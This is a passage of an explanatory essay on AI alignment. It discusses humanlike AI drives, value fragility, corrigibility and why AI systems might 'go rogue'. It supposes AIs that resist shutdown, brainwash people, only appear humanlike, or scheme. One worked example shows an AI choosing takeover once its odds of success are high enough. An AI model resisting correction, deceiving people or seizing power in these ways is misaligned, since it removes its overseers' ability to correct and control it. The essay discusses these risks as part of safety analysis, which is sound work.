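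The difficulties Shanahan raised were largely about consciousness. An AI that could empathise might also be able to suffer, and he asked whether we want to create such a thing. In his book *The Technological Singularity* he also asks how an AI with feelings like ours would feel about the prospect of being copied. Developers copy, pause and delete software all the time. An AI that dreaded this would have a reason to resist shutdown unrelated to instrumental convergence, so giving an AI such feelings would create a safety problem as well as a moral one.

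Shanahan has suggested elsewhere that the parts of consciousness might exist separately, so that an AI could be aware of its surroundings without feeling emotion or being able to suffer. That would ease the moral problem, but such an AI might also lack empathy, and it would be less like the minds we know how to predict.

A copied brain might not stay a copy for long, either. Shanahan's book describes how engineers could adjust a simulated brain's settings to suit a particular task, getting the benefits of a drug like caffeine without its side effects on the body. Each adjustment could make the mind less like the human one it came from. Joe Carlsmith illustrated the risk in a December 2025 talk with the example of a simulated person you needed to trust with something important. You would get to know him well first, and you wouldn't give him an intelligence-enhancing drug on his first day,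 because the drug might change the psychology you had tested.

In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues reject the aim of replicating human intelligence. They call the standard arguments for it morally unacceptable and would rather have a variety of AIs that complement people. They still put empathy and caring at the centre of the work, so they seem to want AIs to have some human traits but not a whole human psychology.

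### Giving an AI human social drives

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes describes his work on a way to copy only part of human psychology. He imagines that someone has worked out how the human cortex produces intelligence and has built an AI that works the same way. The AI has a reward function, which determines what it finds rewarding, and its programmers can write this function however they like. At first the AI behaves like a ruthless sociopath. Humans also have a reward function, made up of innate drives such as the one that makes eating pleasant when we're hungry. Some of these drives lead people to be kind, and Byrnes wants to give an AI similar ones.

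He describes four social drives and would leave out the ones behind spite and aggression.

| Drive | What a person finds rewarding | What it leads to | In the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | A friend feeling happy | Compassion | Yes |
| Approval Reward | A friend thinking well of them | Pride, helpfulness, following norms | Yes |
| Schadenfreude Reward | An enemy suffering | Wanting enemies to suffer | No |
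| Provocation Reward | An enemy feeling bad about them | Picking fights | No |

Sympathy by itself would be dangerous in a powerful AI, which might decide to make everyone feel good by strapping them to tables and giving them heroin. Byrnes thinks the wish for approval counteracts such impulses in people, because it develops into pride in being honest and respecting what others want. An AI would need both drives, and he doesn't know how strong to make each.

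The AI would also have to feel sympathy for the right things. Most people don't care about bacteria, and an AI might feel the same about people. Or it might care so much about teddy bears that it gave them resources that people needed.

Byrnes's favourite idea for making an AI honest is to give it a strong dislike of confusion. He thinks his own scrupulous honesty developed this way. He loved working things out, which made him admire others who did, and he came to take pride in getting things right and explaining them truthfully. He admits that the plan looks convoluted, and he thinks the scenario he is planning for would probably end in human extinction. But he argues that if people are capable of bringing about a good future, sufficiently humanlike AIs probably are too, and that no plan will save us if people aren't.

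That argument leaves out the conditions under which people have behaved well. No human has ever had as much power over everyone else as a superintelligence might have.

### What humanlike minds might do with power

Byrnes also worries that humanlike motives might not make a superintelligence safe. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed, but a superintelligence might know that nobody could ever catch it. If it had the ordinary human wish for admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

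On the other hand, Byrnes notices that he worries about lying even to people who wouldn't much mind, and that he will happily annoy someone by disagreeing in public when he is sure he is right. So he seems to care about honesty itself as well as his reputation. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and Byrnes grants that Lee's power wasn't absolute. He concludes that some good motives could survive an extreme difference in power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way.

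Humanlike minds can also be cruel. Bostrom's sand-counting AI might kill everyone, but it would have no desire to hurt people for its own sake. An AI that enjoyed its enemies' suffering might keep them alive to make them suffer. Byrnes hopes to prevent cruelty by leaving out the drives that cause it, which is possible in his scenario because programmers write the reward function. Language models get their human traits from human writing, which includes torturers and tyrants. Developers can bring out a bad character by accident, as happened when models trained on flawed code declared themselves Nazis.

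A humanlike AI might also resent how people treat it. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss stories of AI revenge because an AI need not feel human resentment, but that reason wouldn't apply to an AI modelled on humans. Carlsmith said in his talk that an AI's situation would be deeply abnormal for a human, and that some measures for keeping AIs safe would be wrong to use on people. Making an AI more humanlike could therefore make its aims easier to guess but also give it a grievance.

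An AI might also only seem humanlike. In the first essay of *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Carlsmith discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, petting them and talking to them. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site said Treadwell had behaved as if he were working with people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects AIs to wear human costumes, because developers train them to seem like us and because the AIs may have reasons to seem more like us than they are. Anyone who hopes to make AI safe by making it humanlike still needs a way to tell whether it is humanlike or only seems so, which is the problem in step 5.

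### Whether human values would pass the same test

If slightly wrong values ruin a strongly optimised world, giving an AI the values of an actual person might not make it safe. Carlsmith explores this problem in *An even deeper atheism*, another essay in the series. Yudkowsky's examples of ruinous values include being content to repeat one perfect experience forever, or to put people into machines that simulate wonderful lives. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse values like these, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would be as bad at running the universe as an AI that maximised paperclips.

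The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines around San Francisco that share a track for several stops and then diverge. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who live by strict rules agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But with unlimited power, the utilitarian might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while the believer might have everyone sing songs of praise in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

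Carlsmith thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, even though their values differ, and he wants to know why. If every difference in values were fatal, nobody could trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after reading a book that slightly changed what they cared about. He doesn't accept that conclusion. People might all agree if they reflected for long enough, but he considers this a convenient assumption that nobody has defended. He accepts elsewhere that AIs differ from people much more than people differ from one another, which could make the problem worse for AIs. But the usual argument for value fragility sets no limit below which a difference is harmless, so it can't explain why human differences would be small enough.

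Carlsmith suggests that the danger therefore depends as much on power as on values. People have always wanted different things, and they manage to live together partly because laws and rivals stop any one person from remaking the world. A reader commenting on the essay points out that ordinary population growth also adds people who don't quite share our values and reduces our share of power, yet few of us think we would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The reader concludes that living alongside many AIs with different values needn't be bad for us, unless they are warlike or unite against humans.

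A balance of power helps only those who have some power. If AIs that wanted staples were competing with AIs that wanted thumbtacks, the two sides might have no reason to leave room for people. Carlsmith thinks that those who hold good values don't need to control everything, but must be strong enough to protect those values.

### Sovereign and corrigible AI

Carlsmith takes a similar approach to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, whose argument he reconstructs in four steps:

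1. Anything like current techniques will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high reward in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that humans would find basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI of this kind could take over the world and reshape it to get what it wants most.
4. So if people build superintelligence this way, it will take over and create a world that is basically worthless to humans.

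Carlsmith finds the claim about strange drives plausible. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that slightly wrong values would be ruinous in an AI that pursued long-term outcomes as hard as it could. But if that is true, a humanlike AI whose drives weren't exactly right would be ruinous too. Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't rely heavily on value fragility, because he thinks current technology is too crude to get an AI's values nearly right. For him, alienness is a reason to expect a large error rather than a small one.

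Carlsmith mainly objects that the argument concerns the wrong kind of AI. It shows at most that current methods can't produce a sovereign AI, one that people could trust to shape the future by its own values without correction. He doesn't think developers should try to build one. Even a sovereign AI with perfect values would take over, because power would help it do good.

Carlsmith wants developers to aim for corrigible AI, which follows instructions and accepts correction even though its values are imperfect. It doesn't have to obey every order. In a talk, he described an AI that, like a conscientious objector, refuses to take part in something abhorrent but doesn't resist being retrained or shut down.

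### Refusing to go rogue

A corrigible AI has to turn down chances to "go rogue", Carlsmith's term for seizing power or escaping human control. He thinks it could do this by judging actions instead of outcomes. For example, a person with a rule against lying won't lie now even if telling the truth will lead her to tell five lies later, whereas someone who wanted to minimise lies would lie now. Someone who wanted to minimise lies would also have a reason to seek power, because power would help them prevent lies, but a rule against lying doesn't by itself give anyone that reason.

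Carlsmith thinks the motive behind the refusal needn't be humanlike as long as it works on the inputs that actually arise. His main comparison is with image classifiers, which make odd mistakes on altered pictures but are still useful, even on many pictures unlike those in their training. He thinks picking out the actions that fit an instruction may be similar to picking out the pictures that contain a cat.

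He also imagines two AIs that behave equally honestly in training. One cares about honesty, and the other about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty in training but not everywhere. If caring about honesty keeps an AI from going rogue, caring about schmonesty may too, provided the concepts agree in the situations the AI actually meets. People's ideas of honesty also differ a little in odd cases, and we don't usually conclude from this that our friends will betray us.

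Small differences matter more when an agent pushes a concept to its extreme. A program that recognises every ordinary cat might still produce something bizarre when asked for the most catlike picture possible. But an honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest thing she could do. Carlsmith hopes an AI could use its rules in the same way. He has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to disaster, but no comparable argument about slightly wrong rules against going rogue.

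The comparison with classifiers is less comforting when an error could do far more harm. A program that mislabels one cat in a thousand is still useful, but Carlsmith agrees that the standard must be far higher for an AI that could take over the world. Accepting even one in a thousand good chances to do so would be too many. He hopes that if a few copies of an AI went rogue, people could use the rest to deal with them. That requires the failures to be isolated, which they weren't in the attack on Hugging Face.

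### What could still go wrong

An AI's rules have to compete with whatever else it wants. Companies will want AIs that can spend years pursuing a goal such as making money, and Carlsmith accepts that this gives an AI some reason to seek power. He thinks the outcome depends on how much the AI wants the power, how satisfied it is with its best permitted option, how averse it is to going rogue, and how much it minds failing.

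Suppose an AI gives a successful takeover a score of 100, a failed one 0 and its best permitted option 50, and subtracts 20 from any option that breaks its rules. If a takeover has a 60% chance of success, its expected score is 60 − 20 = 40, so the AI obeys. If the chance is 90%, the score is 90 − 20 = 70, so the AI tries to take over. The AI's motives are the same in both cases, but in the second, people have done less to limit its options. This is why Carlsmith wants developers to restrict what an AI can do as well as shape what it wants.

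If the penalty were infinite, the AI might focus only on reducing its chance of breaking a rule and do nothing useful, since almost any action carries a tiny chance of breaking one. Carlsmith therefore thinks the penalty has to be finite. The filter he hopes for would then fail if the AI expected to gain enough from breaking a rule.

An AI may also find a way to cause the same harm without breaking its rules. If it won't lie, for example, it can look for a way to take over without lying. Carlsmith notes that this problem would arise even if the AI's rules perfectly matched human ideals of virtue, so it doesn't depend on the AI's mind being alien.

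Other difficulties do get worse as an AI gets stranger. One of its many odd drives might turn into a long-term goal, which would give the AI a reason to scheme. Even an AI that wasn't scheming would be harder to predict, because people would struggle to work out how something like schmonesty applies to a new case. Carlsmith hopes that less capable AIs can help researchers find a better method before anyone has to rely on superhuman AIs with strange drives.

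### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect corrigibility to fail

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is a better near-term aim than sovereign AI. According to Carlsmith, they mostly have limited tasks in mind for it, such as buying time or helping to enhance human abilities. But they expect attempts to build corrigible AI to fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares's basic reason is instrumental convergence. A corrigible AI would have imperfect values and would somehow have to ignore that taking over would serve those values. They also argue in their book that an AI with many complicated preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always benefit somewhat from using more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI only some interest in taking over, which its rules and the risk of failure might outweigh. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume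 that a takeover would have almost no downside for the AI. That may be fair for a superintelligence, but it is much less plausible for the AIs that come before it.

Yudkowsky has also argued that powerful agents will tend to pursue one consistent set of outcomes, because inconsistent agents waste resources. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a little for each improvement. If it starts with C, someone can charge it to trade C for B, B for A, and A for C, which leaves it with C again and less money. A rule against lying can also look inconsistent, since it may require refusing to tell one lie today even if that leads to telling five tomorrow.

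But Carlsmith points out that an agent with such a rule can still rank its options consistently each time it chooses. Even if following the rule made the agent worse off over time, the loss might be too small to matter. A person who wants to succeed usually gains more from going to the gym or learning to speak in public than from making their preferences perfectly consistent.

Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest reason may be how large a change an AI would have to go through. They say a superintelligence would "constantly be in situations that are radically unlike its training environment" because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers could avoid much of this by making an AI more capable only while it has no chance to go rogue, then testing it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. Developers might also be able to keep training it on the work it actually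 does.

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, a reader doubts that current training can instil deep rules. The reader thinks people follow norms largely because it feels good to think of themselves as decent, whereas training an AI to complete tasks would teach it to see an order to stop as an obstacle. On this view, the AI's rules would be superficial, and its underlying aim would still be to complete the task. This is close to Byrnes's account of approval and pride. If the reader is right, making an alien mind safe might require giving it at least one fairly human motive.

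An audience member at Carlsmith's talk asked him to consider a company whose AIs already do nearly all its research. The AIs discover a new design, inspired more by the human brain, that learns far more efficiently. China got hold of the old system two months ago, so the company's leaders want to put a million copies of the new one in charge of research as soon as possible. Carlsmith agreed that a fundamentally new kind of AI would be a very good reason to worry that existing safety methods would stop working. The design's resemblance to the human brain would offer little reassurance if nobody had time to find out what the new system's goals were.
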